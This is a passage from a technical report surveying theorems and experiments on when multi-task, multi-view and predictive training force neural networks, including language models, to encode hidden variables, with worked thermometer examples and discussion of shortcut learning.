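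## How many tasks force a network to encode the hidden variable

Recordings can show that a brain or a network encodes a hidden variable, but not why. One possible explanation is that the system has many tasks and couldn't perform them all well without encoding the variable. Several recent theorems give conditions under which a system that performs enough tasks as well as possible must also hold an estimate of the hidden variable.

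The idea works even with one yes-or-no task, because a learner's confidence in its answer can reveal its estimate of the hidden variable. Suppose a learner gets temperature readings with a typical error of half a degree and has to give the probability that the room is below 18 degrees. If it gives the best answer the readings allow, and that answer is 0.977, its estimate must be 17 degrees, because with bell-shaped errors that probability corresponds to an estimate two typical errors below the boundary.

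### From confidence to distance

Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations Through Multi-Task Learning*, extend this reasoning to several hidden variables at once. The hidden state of the world is a list of D numbers, x\*, such as temperature and humidity when D is 2. At each time step t, bell-shaped noise of size σ shifts these numbers:

X(t) = x\* + σ × noise.

The system receives f(X(t)) instead of X(t), where f is a fixed function that scrambles the numbers, for example by passing two of them through a random neural network. The function can be as complicated as we like, as long as it never gives the same output for two different inputs.

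Each task is to decide whether c · x\* is greater than b, where c is a direction of length 1 and b is an offset. With two hidden variables, the boundary between yes and no is a straight line in the hidden space, perpendicular to c, but it can be extremely crooked in the scrambled observations.

An optimal system answers each task with the probability of a yes, given everything it has observed so far. After t observations, the best estimate of x\* is the average of the unscrambled observations, μ, which has a typical error of σ/√t in each variable. If μ is a distance k from the boundary, on the yes side, the optimal answer is

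p = Φ(k√t / σ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. We can also run this formula backwards to get the distance from the answer:

k = (σ/√t) × Φ⁻¹(p).

Each distance gives one equation, c · μ = k + b. D tasks with linearly independent directions give D equations in D unknowns, so only one μ is possible. Vafidis and colleagues compare this to finding a phone's position from its distances to several cell towers.

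The system computes its answers from its internal state, so anything we can work out from the answers was already in the state. Any system that is optimal at such a set of tasks must therefore encode μ, whatever its architecture and however it learned the tasks.

### Two boundaries and a point

Suppose σ/√t is 0.1, as it would be after four observations with σ = 0.2. Two tasks have boundaries through the origin, with directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the system answers 0.841 and 0.977. These are the values of Φ at 1 and 2, so the distances are 0.1 and 0.2. The equations are

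μ₁ = 0.1 and 0.6μ₁ + 0.8μ₂ = 0.2,

which give μ₂ = 0.14/0.8 = 0.175. The system's estimate is (0.1, 0.175).

With only the first task, μ could be anywhere on the line where μ₁ = 0.1. A system that estimated (0.1, −0.4) would give the same answer as one that estimated (0.1, 0.3). Another task with direction (1, 0) and a different offset would not determine μ₂, because its equation also involves only μ₁.

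The theorem therefore needs D independent tests, meaning tasks whose directions are linearly independent. This differs from the conditional independence of measurements, which concerns their errors. Nearly parallel directions meet the requirement but amplify errors. If the second direction were (0.995, 0.1), an error of 0.01 in its distance would shift μ₂ by 0.1.

Real systems are never quite optimal, but extra tasks help to detect their errors and average them out. A third task with direction (0, 1) should get the answer Φ(1.75), or 0.960. If its answer is inconsistent with the other two, at least one of the three is wrong. If the errors are independent and average zero, the error in the combined estimate shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tasks.

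The theorem also implies that a decoder can approximately recover μ with a weighted sum of the network's activity. This is because networks usually produce a probability by passing such a sum through an S-shaped function, the sigmoid, which has nearly the same shape as Φ after rescaling. In the example, this approximation gives (0.098, 0.203) instead of (0.1, 0.175), so it is accurate close to a boundary but overestimates distances further away. When there are many more tasks than hidden variables and the tasks' directions are random, the variables also end up at right angles to each other in the network's activity.

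### Why certainty hides the distance

Without noise, the argument fails. The optimal answers for a point that is 0.1, 0.2 or 0.4 from a boundary depend on how uncertain the estimate is:

| Distance from the boundary | Typical error 0.3 | Typical error 0.1 | No error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.631 | 0.841 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.748 | 0.977 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.909 | 0.99997 | 1 |

A system with perfect observations answers 1 for every point on the yes side of a boundary, so its answers don't contain the point's distance from that boundary. In the example, any point on the yes side of both boundaries gets the answers 1 and 1.

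*Beyond Task Success* (Meng, Austin and Achim, 2026) defines the coarsest state that is sufficient for a given set of tasks, which is the least a system must store to solve them. Two situations share such a state if every task has the same right answer in both. Adding tasks can split these states but never merge them. For example, 24 straight boundaries can divide a plane into at most 301 regions, and a system with noise-free observations only has to store which region contains x\*. More tasks make the regions smaller, so the state has to locate x\* more precisely. But neighbouring regions don't need similar codes, so the codes could be 301 arbitrary names.

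The theorem also depends on where the noise enters. Vafidis and colleagues add it to the hidden variables before f scrambles them, so every noisy observation looks exactly like a clean observation of a slightly different world. In most instruments the noise enters afterward, and a jittery display can show combinations of readings that no temperature would produce. Vafidis and colleagues compare the hidden plane to a sheet of paper that f has crumpled into a ball. Noise added after the crumpling can push a point to a fold that is far away on the flat sheet, so the theorem then holds only if the noise is small compared with the distance between folds.

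### What trained networks learned

To test the theorem, Vafidis and colleagues trained recurrent networks, in which the activity at each step feeds into the next. A network with 64 neurons received 20 noisy, scrambled observations of two hidden variables and then had to perform all its tasks at once. Each training label was only a yes or a no, but a network minimises its average error on such labels by learning the probability of each answer.

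The researchers then froze the network and fitted a linear decoder for the hidden variables, using three quadrants of the hidden plane. In the fourth quadrant, the decoder had a median r² of 0.96, where 1 would be perfect. Decoders fitted on all four quadrants reached 0.97. Even an ideal system could not have exceeded about 0.976, because 20 noisy observations leave some uncertainty.

The networks themselves had trained on all four quadrants, so this result describes the format of their representation, not how well they perform in unfamiliar situations. In an experiment that comes closer to testing that, the researchers correlated the two hidden variables during training, so that the networks rarely saw one high and the other low, and then tested all combinations equally. The decoders worked well until the correlation was very close to 1 and failed only when it was exactly 1.

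With more hidden variables, decoding was poor when there were fewer tasks than variables and improved once the number of tasks reached the number of variables, D, as the theorem predicts. For recurrent networks, the improvement was abrupt when D was small and more gradual when it was large. Small transformers, the architecture behind most language models, did almost perfectly as soon as there were D tasks. Ten tasks are enough for ten hidden variables, even though those variables have 1,024 combinations of high and low values.

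Noise helped in the way the theory suggests. Recurrent networks trained without it did not form the flat sheet of stable states that the others used to store their estimate. More noise during training improved decoding in the unseen quadrant, even though the networks got more of their training answers wrong. With extra noise, training on about three tasks could work as well as training on twelve without it. The table shows why. With a typical error of 0.1, the correct answer for a point 0.4 from the boundary is 0.99997, which a network can hardly learn to distinguish from 1. With a typical error of 0.3, the correct answer is 0.909.

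### Networks that managed without noise

The guarantee requires noise, but networks can sometimes achieve the same result without it. Vafidis and colleagues built on *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023), which used no noise. Johnston and Fusi's networks processed each input in a single pass. Five hidden variables determined the inputs, which were spread over nearly 200 dimensions, and each task divided the hidden space with a random flat boundary.

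When the network was trained on one task, its activity collapsed onto a line and encoded little except the answer. With eight tasks, a classifier for a new task, fitted on one half of the hidden space, was more than 90 per cent correct on the other half. With nine tasks, decoders for the hidden variables' values, also fitted on one half, reached an r² of 0.8 on the other.

The second result is surprising because the labels contain no information about size: when the boundaries pass through the centre of the space, doubling all five hidden variables leaves every label unchanged. The networks must have taken the sizes from their inputs, and training did not remove them. Johnston and Fusi explain this by proposing that training strengthens a part of the activity with as many dimensions as there are tasks or hidden variables, whichever is fewer. Their explanation describes what training tends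 to do and doesn't establish a requirement for every successful network.

The researchers also found tasks that don't force a network to encode the hidden variables. They divided the hidden space into a grid and assigned each cell yes or no at random, a bit like a rule that runs a fan between 5 and 10 degrees and between 20 and 25, but at no other temperature. The right answers depended only on the hidden variables, yet networks trained on 15 such tasks did not recover them. Knowing the answer to one grid task does little to help predict the answer to another, so the network gains nothing from a shared map. When the researchers combined 15 flat-boundary tasks with 45 grid tasks, the networks did recover the hidden variables, with only a moderate loss.

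Tasks must therefore depend on the hidden variable in related ways. The theorem of Vafidis and colleagues satisfies this condition by requiring flat boundaries, though their networks also worked with a mixture of flat boundaries and curved ones of the form x₁ × x₂ = constant.

### One task at a time

The tasks also have to draw on the same internal state. Vafidis and colleagues gave a recurrent network two tasks, one about the difference between x₁ and x₂ and the other about their sum. These two directions span the plane, but this time a cue indicated which task to perform. The network learned to track the difference in one region of its activity and the sum in another. On any given trial, it discarded the combination that the task didn't require, so no decoder could recover both hidden variables.

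This limits the claim that only competence matters, regardless of how the system acquired it. The network was competent at both tasks but never held both answers at once. If the cue had come after the observations, the network would have had to keep enough information for either task, and the theorem's argument would have applied again.

Johnston and Fusi's networks had no cue, and they still succeeded when each training example had a label for only one task, though they needed 11 tasks instead of 8 to reach 90 per cent on new classifications, and 14 instead of 9 to reach an r² of 0.8. Feedback on one task at a time is therefore much less of a problem than knowing in advance which task will matter. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that brains avoid the problem because the circuits for old tasks stay active while the animal performs a new one. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test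 it.

### The best possible network may store less

Wang and colleagues prove a result without noise and without requiring optimal probabilities. Their theorem describes the networks with the lowest possible training loss, and it makes five assumptions:

- Each hidden variable has two values, and each label is simply the value of one of them.
- Every combination of values is equally common.
- The inputs are either unrelated to one another or similar in the same way as the labels.
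- Training includes a small penalty on large weights.
- The hidden layer has at least two neurons for each label.

Under these assumptions, every lowest-loss network with one hidden layer and ReLU neurons has perfectly parallel directions for all the hidden variables. For deeper networks, the paper shows only that one such arrangement is a strict local minimum. Any small change to it raises the loss, but some other arrangement might have a lower loss.

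In the lowest-loss network, all inputs with the same labels produce the same hidden activity. If the labels indicate only whether a room is below 18 degrees, the network has the same hidden activity at 5 degrees as at 17. This is again the coarsest sufficient state, now with a simple geometry. The theorem therefore guarantees that the network represents the yes-or-no variables in the labels in an abstract format, and rules out any finer distinctions.

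Johnston and Fusi's networks kept the sizes of the hidden variables, which is compatible with the result above because their set-up doesn't meet its assumptions. Nine labels have 512 combinations, but nine flat boundaries through the centre of a five-dimensional space can produce at most 326 of them, so the combinations cannot all be equally common. With many overlapping tasks, a network is under more pressure to keep a graded map than with one task per variable.

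### Categories and the choice of axes

None of the arguments about flat boundaries picks out temperature and humidity as the two variables. Random boundaries are just as flat if we describe the plane by two mixtures of temperature and humidity, as in the rotation problem for factor models. A network that holds μ holds any such mixture equally well, and the researcher chooses the axes when fitting the decoder. In the theorem of Wang and colleagues, the labels determine the axes instead.

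*Winner-Take-All bottlenecks enforce disentangled symbolic representations in multi-task learning* (Gutheil, Hitzginger and Legenstein, 2026) derives the axes from the network's architecture. The hidden variables are categories, such as an object's shape and colour. Just before its output, the network has a layer with one group of neurons for each hidden variable, and only the most active neuron in each group stays on. The theorem assumes that each group has as many neurons as its variable has categories, that different combinations of categories produce different inputs, and that the network performs all its tasks perfectly.

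The target for each task is a probability, which the researchers compute by adding up one weight for each category present and applying the sigmoid. If the table of weights has full rank, the layer must contain the original variables, though the order of the variables and of their categories is arbitrary. It can't contain mixtures, because a mixture of shape and colour would not leave exactly one neuron on in each group. In the theorem of Vafidis and colleagues, noise supplied the graded probabilities. This set-up has no noise, but the trainer supplies those probabilities directly as targets.

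Choosing a single winner makes the network difficult to train to perfect performance. With five variables of five categories each and 30 tasks, only three of five training runs succeeded, and all three recovered the variables. Results were similar for pictures of coloured shapes, where three runs recovered all 29 categories and the other two recovered 26 and 28. The networks still recovered the relevant variables when the researchers added five others that affected the inputs but none of the tasks.

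The full-rank condition requires 25 tasks for 25 categories, but Gutheil and colleagues found that 20 were enough, while runs with fewer did not reach perfect performance. This is probably because an object has exactly one of the five colours, so four yes-or-no facts about its colour determine the fifth. The same is true of the other four variables, which gives 20 independent facts in total.

### Who supplies the answers

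In all these results, the labels come from the hidden variable itself. Researchers can arrange this in a simulation because they choose x\* and compute the labels from it. Outside a simulation, someone or something has to measure the variable to produce the labels.

Suppose a trainer marks every answer by the electronic display, which reads five degrees too high whenever the sun shines on it. The learner has to say whether to run the heater, whether to run the fan and whether the pipes may freeze, and its inputs include the brightness of the room. On a sunny day at 22 degrees, the display shows 27, and the trainer counts "run the fan" as correct. To give the answers most likely to be marked correct, the learner has to predict the display, so by the earlier reasoning its state must encode 27. A hundred more tasks marked by the same display would only make it encode 27 more precisely. The theorem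 still holds, but x\* is now the display's reading instead of the room's temperature.

Errors in the labels distort the representation to the extent that the learner can predict them from its inputs. If the display jitters at random, or if nothing in the inputs reveals the sunshine, the learner can't predict the display's error on each occasion and can allow for it only on average. Its answers become less certain, but its state still follows the temperature, perhaps with a constant offset.

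Using a different instrument to mark each task helps, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. If the inputs reveal the errors of N instruments, then N tasks determine N sums, each the temperature plus one instrument's error, but there are N + 1 unknowns. Averaging the sums gives a good estimate of the temperature if the errors are unrelated, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the learner will compute the average.

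Vafidis and colleagues suggest that individuals whose daily tasks together span the space of hidden variables can converge on a shared representation that is aligned with reality. But the theorem supports convergence on whatever determines which answers count as right, so two learners graded by the same faulty display would converge on what it shows, even where that differs from reality.

Animals may get more reliable labels than networks with human labellers do. In Johnston and Fusi's example, an animal eats a berry and finds out later whether it was poisonous. The poison itself causes the illness, whatever the berry looked like, so the label comes directly from the hidden variable, without an instrument to measure it. Feedback from taste would be less reliable, because an artificial sweetener would be labelled as sugar.

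### Prediction as a supply of tasks

A learner can also get tasks without a labeller, by predicting what it will observe next. Johnston and Fusi, Vafidis and colleagues, and Gutheil and colleagues all mention prediction as a likely source of many tasks at once. For a system that predicts the next word of a text, every word in the vocabulary is a yes-or-no task, and because the next word is rarely certain, most answers are graded probabilities. Graded predictions about the flash tracked the hidden slider in the same way.

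Adding actions can increase the number of tasks a network has to solve. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025), a network receives an observation and a movement and has to predict what it will observe after the movement. Each possible movement creates a different prediction task that depends on the same hidden position. Such training sometimes produces a map of the environment, and the paper cites recent work in which allowing longer movements made the map more accurate and stable.

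Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, prove a theorem about next-word prediction that resembles the results on labelled tasks. They assume that a set of hidden concepts, each with a few possible values, generates both the text so far and the next word. If the model predicts perfectly, its final representation of the text is approximately

A × (log-probabilities of all combinations of concepts, given the text) + b,

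where A is a fixed table of weights and b is a constant. One condition is that enough words have linearly independent differences between their output weights, which plays the part of the task directions. Others require the text and the next word together to almost determine the concepts, and the probabilities of the concepts to change little from one word to another.

Twenty yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations, while a language model's representation typically has thousands of numbers. A matrix that maps a million numbers to a few thousand generally cannot be inverted. In that case, the theorem shows that the representation depends linearly on the log-probabilities, but it doesn't guarantee that we can recover all of them from the representation.

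The theorem also assumes that the text affects the next word only through the concepts. But "Francisco" is likely after "San" partly because of the word "San" itself. The assumption would hold here only if the concepts included facts about the wording, so we cannot use the theorem to determine whether a given concept is a feature of the world or of the text.

The difficulty with labels remains, because whatever a learner predicts is itself a measurement. If the learner has to predict the electronic sensor's next reading from its last one, it can do very well by copying the last reading, and when the sensor sticks at 35, this prediction is always right. If it has to predict the sensor's reading from the mercury thermometer and the shivering instead, it cannot predict the sensor's own errors, as long as they are unrelated to the errors of the other two. The information about temperature is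 then the most useful part of its inputs.

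## What a network can recover from several views, and when it relies on one

A network can train without labels by predicting one instrument's readings from those of the others, but this requires more than one kind of instrument. A network generally cannot recover hidden variables from unlabelled observations of a single kind, however much data it has. A second view of the same situation makes recovery possible under some strong assumptions, though a network that could use both views may still learn to rely on one.

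### What one kind of data leaves open

A plot can show the rotation problem of factor models. If temperature and humidity are independent and follow bell curves on the same standard scale, plotting many occasions with temperature on the horizontal axis and humidity on the vertical axis gives a round cloud. Rotating the cloud by 45 degrees doesn't change its shape, so mixtures of the two variables fit the data as well as the variables themselves.

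If the instruments respond linearly, hidden variables that do not follow bell curves avoid this problem. Two variables that are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1 fill a square, and a turned square looks different. But a network that can learn curved relations can stretch each variable until it follows a bell curve, turn the cloud of points, and squeeze each new variable back into the range from 0 to 1. This produces the same evenly filled square as before. A point with temperature 0.9 and humidity 0.5 moves to (0.82, 0.82). If only the humidity rises to 0.9, the new point is (0.5, 0.97), so a change in one real variable changes both of the new ones.

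*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proved that infinitely many such replacements exist for any two or more independent hidden variables with a probability density. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen had published a result that makes it even harder to distinguish a hidden variable from a reading. As *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) explains, from any two observed variables we can construct a quantity that is independent of the first. For example, we could rank each mercury reading among those that occur with the same electronic reading. This rank is equally likely to be high or low whatever the electronic reading is. The electronic reading and the rank then pass as two independent hidden variables that fully explain the data, and the copying learner's inner number is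 one of them.

These results concern the general case, and real data may have extra structure that a network can use. To see how much this helps, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 networks with six methods on seven image datasets. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good networks without labels.

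*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) reviews several ways to resolve this ambiguity, most of which require additional information. For example, suppose the learner knows the time of day, and temperature varies more by day while humidity varies more by night. The cloud of data points is then wide by day and tall by night, and a turned version no longer fits both. When the relations are curved, one of the proofs requires more conditions like day and night than there are hidden variables, and it recovers each variable only on an unknown scale.

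### Making two views agree

A second view can replace this extra information. Suppose sunshine warms the mercury thermometer by a varying amount, a, and a light meter shows exactly how much. The electronic sensor heats itself by an unrelated amount, b, which a second dial shows. If T is the temperature, one view is (T + a, a) and the other is (T + b, b). A network computes a weighted sum from each view, and its training rewards agreement between the two sums. The first sum is

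w₁(T + a) + w₂a = w₁T + (w₁ + w₂)a.

The second view contains no information about the sunshine, a, so the sums can always agree only if w₂ = −w₁, which cancels a out of the first sum. The self-heating cancels out of the other sum in the same way. If the mercury reads 23 with 3 degrees added by sunshine, and the sensor reads 21 with 1 degree added by self-heating, both sums are 20 times the same multiplier. The network has recovered the temperature without labels or any indication of which influences were errors. Setting every weight to zero would also make the sums agree, so the training must require them to vary.

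This is a simple case of canonical correlation analysis, which Harold Hotelling introduced in the 1930s. The method takes two sets of measurements and finds a weighted sum of each, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) points out that if this correlation is exactly 1, the two views have a common part in the sense of Gács and Körner, a quantity that we can compute from either view alone.

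Von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, extended the idea to curved relations. They call the hidden variables that two views share the content, c, and those that may change between the views the style, s. The views are x = f(c, s) and x′ = f(c, s′), and training finds a function g that minimises

average of |g(x) − g(x′)|² − H(g(x)).

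The first term penalises differences between g's two outputs, and the entropy H rewards outputs that spread evenly over the available range. If g depended on the style s, some changes of style would make the two outputs differ. If g left out part of the content c, its outputs could not fill the range. The best g is therefore an invertible function of c, so it preserves all the information about c and adds nothing from s.

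In simulations with five content and five style variables, decoders recovered the content with an r² of at least 0.98. They recovered the style with an r² of 0.07 when it was independent of the content and 0.80 when the content influenced it. A decoder can predict style from content whenever the two are related, so the 0.80 does not show that the network had stored the style.

### Assumptions and remaining freedom

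The theorem assumes that each view determines all the hidden variables behind it, without noise. This is a strict form of the redundancy condition for natural latents. A mercury reading of 23 could come from a warm room or a sunny window, so it doesn't meet the condition unless the view also includes the light meter. The theorem also requires every style variable to have some chance of changing between views. If the same sunshine always warmed both instruments, the sunshine would count as content.

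The theorem also assumes that the agreement holds for all possible observations, not just those in the training set. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* describes what can go wrong with a finite number of examples. A sufficiently flexible network could memorise a thousand pairs of views and give each pair an arbitrary code. The two outputs would agree on every pair, and the codes could be well spread out, but the codes would be unrelated to the temperature. Requiring the network to reconstruct its inputs doesn't solve this, since it could memorise a different code for each example and its reconstruction. The simulations suggest that ordinary training can avoid this outcome, but the theorem does not rule it out.

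Even when all the assumptions hold, the scale remains unknown, so the network's output could be the temperature, its double or its cube. Several shared variables can also remain mixed together. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability*, show how more views can narrow this down. In their example there are six hidden variables, and each of four views depends on five of them:

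| Views compared | Hidden variables they share |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| All four | 1, 2 |

Comparing more views isolates smaller groups, but variables 1 and 2 affect every view, so no comparison separates them. Yao, Xu and colleagues prove that one network per view can recover all the shared groups, even if their sizes are unknown in advance. To measure temperature separately from humidity in this way, a learner would need some views that depend on only one of them.

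*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (2026) gives extra conditions under which a network can recover the style as well as the content. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) shows how to separate the hidden variables that two sets of observations share from those that affect only one set. *Hierarchical Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Data* (2026) recovers the variables for each combination of data sources only up to a rotation, so each group of variables has the same problem as the round cloud.

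### The representation as a measurement

Whatever a network recovers, its state is a new measurement of the hidden variables. In *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*, Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) formalize this by writing a learned representation as h(Z), where Z is the set of hidden variables that affect it and h is its measurement function. The representation measures a variable exclusively if no other hidden variable affects the representation.

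Checking this takes more than correlation, because hidden variables can influence one another. A state that depends only on temperature will still help predict humidity if warm days are usually humid. The test is whether the state still varies with humidity when temperature and all other hidden variables are held fixed. The Test-based Measurement Exclusivity score, or T-MEX, counts how many such tests disagree with what the state is supposed to measure, so the best score is 0. Suppose a state should depend on temperature but not on humidity or sunlight. If the tests show that it depends on temperature and humidity, the score is 1 because only the humidity result disagrees.

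Yao, Huang and colleagues compared three networks that were supposed to recover the first of three hidden variables. The second network had hardly any training. The third was a copy of the first network, with small amounts of the other two variables added to its output.

| Network | T-MEX | r² for variable 1 | r² for variable 2 | r² for variable 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
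| Barely trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Contaminated | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 | 0.66 |

These are averages over 50 datasets. Each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, so even a perfect network would score about 0.1. The r² values are misleading here, because decoders recovered variables 2 and 3 better from the good network than from the contaminated one.

T-MEX counts unwanted influences but doesn't measure their size, so with a large enough dataset even a tiny influence can count. If we treat each instrument's error as a hidden variable, the copying learner's state depends on the temperature and one error, while the pooling learner's median depends on the temperature and all three. With enough data, the copying learner would score 1 and the pooling learner 3, even though the pooling learner keeps working when the sensor sticks and the copying learner doesn't. Computing the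 score also requires true values of the hidden variables for at least some cases.

### Good enough to adjust, not to estimate

An unknown scale is harmless for some purposes. Suppose that when a bedroom is warm at bedtime, people sleep worse and are more likely to open the window. Temperature is then a confounder, a variable that affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. We can estimate the effect of opening the window by comparing nights with the same bedtime temperature. If a representation gives each temperature its own number, the nights fall into the same groups whether those numbers are degrees or their cubes. Yao, Huang and colleagues prove that the estimated effect is therefore the same. In practice, the adjustment also has to allow for curved relationships, because a straight-line correction can fail on a distorted scale.

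The scale matters if we want the effect of the temperature itself. If each extra degree costs six minutes of sleep, but the representation rises by two for every degree, the estimate will be three minutes per unit. If the representation falls as the room warms, warmth will seem to improve sleep. When a network has learned both the cause and the outcome on unknown scales, with multipliers α₁ and α₂, a true effect of size k becomes

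estimated effect = (α₂/α₁) × k.

More data of the same kind would not reveal the multipliers. Someone has to measure the temperature and the sleep directly, at least in some cases.

Errors in a representation can also distort an estimated effect if they are related to the supposed cause. Suppose ants groom each other in half of all video frames, whether or not the experimenters have exposed them to a chemical. A classifier labels 90 per cent of frames correctly in each group, but its errors are all false positives for exposed ants and all missed grooming for the others. It will label 60 per cent of frames with exposed ants as grooming and 40 per cent of the rest, so the estimated effect will be 20 percentage points when the true effect is zero.

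Yao, Huang and colleagues looked for this problem in 2,400 classifiers trained on real videos from such an experiment. Among those with more than 80 per cent accuracy, they tested whether the predictions still depended on the treatment once the true behaviour was known. Classifiers whose predictions did still depend on it had larger errors on average in the estimated treatment effect (p = 0.0047). Accuracy alone did not guarantee that a classifier was responding to grooming rather than to something else that differed between the groups.

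### Learning about one signal and ignoring another

A network has learned a shortcut when it uses a convenient cue instead of the one its designers intended. The cue works on the training data but fails when it no longer accompanies the right answer. In this report's terms, the network has usually learned a single-measurement feature, even though its inputs contained other measurements it could have used.

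Animals can do something similar. In the late 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin trained rats to press a lever for food and then taught them that a noise signalled a shock. After 16 trials with the noise alone, he gave them eight trials with the noise and a light together, again followed by a shock. He then tested the light alone. Frightened rats press less, so he measured their fear by counting presses during the light and during an equal period just before it, then dividing the first count by the sum of the two. A ratio of 0.5 means no fear, and 0 means the rats stopped pressing during the light. The ratio was 0.45 for these rats, but 0.05 for rats that had received only the eight trials with both signals. Both groups had experienced the light and the shock together equally often, but the rats that already relied on the noise had learned almost nothing about the light.

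This effect is called blocking. In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained it with a rule in which animals learn from errors in prediction:

change in a signal's weight = learning rate × (outcome − prediction from all signals present).

If the noise already predicts the shock perfectly, the bracket is zero and the light's weight doesn't change. But in 2016, Elisa Maes and colleagues reported 15 experiments in which they found no blocking, so it may depend on procedural details that researchers don't fully understand.

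The same rule trains simple neural networks, except that each weight's change is also multiplied by the strength of its input. This can favour one cue even when both are present from the start. Suppose two cues predict the answer equally well, but the first has a strength of 1 and the second a strength of 0.2. The second weight grows a fifth as fast and is then multiplied by an input a fifth as strong, so the second cue contributes 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 times as much to the prediction as the first. Learning stops once the predictions are right, and by then 96 per cent of the prediction comes from the first cue. If the two cues later disagree, the network will follow the first. The most accurate weights for noisy instruments also favour one sensor, but here the two cues are equally accurate.

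Larger networks are more complicated but often have a similar bias. In 2020, Harshay Shah and colleagues found networks that relied entirely on the simplest of several predictive features. Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested image classifiers on pictures whose shape and texture disagreed, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When a standard network's answer matched either the shape or the texture, it matched the shape 22 per cent of the time, compared with about 96 per cent for people.

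### Breaking the link between cues

The same researchers retrained the network on images whose textures they had replaced with the styles of randomly chosen paintings. Texture no longer predicted the answer, and the network's bias towards shape rose to 81 per cent.

Training with paired views needs similar care. Von Kügelgen and colleagues made pairs by altering computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object, then checked what the networks had encoded:

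| How the two views differed | Accuracy for kind of object | r² for background colour |
|---|---|---|
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Changed colours | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and changed colours | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With small crops alone, the background colour could be decoded perfectly from the network's representation, but the kind of object could be decoded no better than by guessing among seven. One likely reason is that a small crop can miss much of the object but usually includes some background. Changing the colours as well removed background colour as a shortcut, and the kind of object became perfectly decodable. This worked because the researchers knew which cue to disrupt. If the task had been to recognise the background, changing the colours would have destroyed the information the network needed.

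Sometimes a network encodes the right cue but its last layer makes little use of it. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95 per cent of the training pictures show waterbirds over water or land birds over land. In 2022, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues reported that an ordinary network was right about 75 per cent of the time on the worst combination of bird and background. Retraining only its last layer on a small balanced set raised this to about 93 per cent. The earlier layers had encoded the birds well enough, but the original last layer relied too much on the background.

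Another remedy is to withhold a cue during training. Suppose a learner estimates the temperature with a weighted sum of the mercury and electronic readings, whose typical errors are 0.5 and 0.2 degrees. The room averages 20 degrees and typically varies by 3. In some training cases, the trainer replaces the electronic reading with a constant 20. The best weights then give these estimates when the sensor later sticks at 35:

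| Cases with the sensor withheld | Weight on mercury | Weight on sensor | Typical error, both working | Afternoon at 20 degrees | Night at 16 degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 32.9 | 32.4 |
| 10% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 23.5 | 20.2 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.47 | 21.2 | 17.3 |

Withholding the sensor in one training case out of ten keeps the fan off in the afternoon, but only the learner trained without it half the time also runs the heater at night. Withholding it that often more than doubles the typical error while both instruments work. That learner also relies almost entirely on the mercury thermometer, so it would fail if that thermometer broke instead.

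A more flexible learner could notice when the trainer has withheld the sensor's reading and switch to the mercury only then. This would preserve its accuracy, but the learner might still trust a stuck sensor, because 35 looks like a valid reading, not a missing one. Training with false readings would prepare it better for this, especially if a third instrument helped it work out which reading was wrong.

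Withholding information at random can also help networks that learn from two views. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* discusses a model with one internal state for what the views share and a private state for each view. The model can ignore the shared state and reconstruct each view from its private state alone. Randomly switching off parts of both kinds of state during training gave most of the measured improvement. However, no theorem guarantees that the model will separate shared from private information.

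It is hard to predict from theory alone which remedy will work. In *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) combined constraints meant to recover hidden causes with different training tasks, such as reconstructing a whole input or predicting a missing part. They found that how well the constraints worked depended strongly on the task.

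## Whether language models represent the world or the text

A network generally needs more than one view of a situation to recover the hidden variables behind it. In pre-training, the first stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Even if text is its only input, that text can offer many views of the same kind of situation because it comes from an enormous number of people. For example, the model has never been in a cold room, but many of those people have, and they wrote about it separately.

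### One channel, many authors

Suppose 101 people write down which of two towns is further north, and each has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time. If they all copied the answer from the same map, the majority is right only 60 per cent of the time.

Real text falls somewhere in between. If n people report a number, with errors of typical size σ that correlate with one another at ρ, the average of their reports has an error variance of

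σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

With a correlation of only 0.1, a million reports are about as good as ten independent ones.

Text can reasonably be treated as many measurements. One author walked between the towns, another used a map and a third used satellite positioning, and their typing errors and lies have little in common. But everything they learned reaches the model as words, and authors copy one another's mistakes. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, adds that people often write about things that are absent, past or invented, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

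I think whether a language model represents the world or only the text depends on how many authors share an error. Text works like many measurements when only a few authors are wrong, because the others outnumber them, but like a single measurement when nearly everyone is wrong in the same way.

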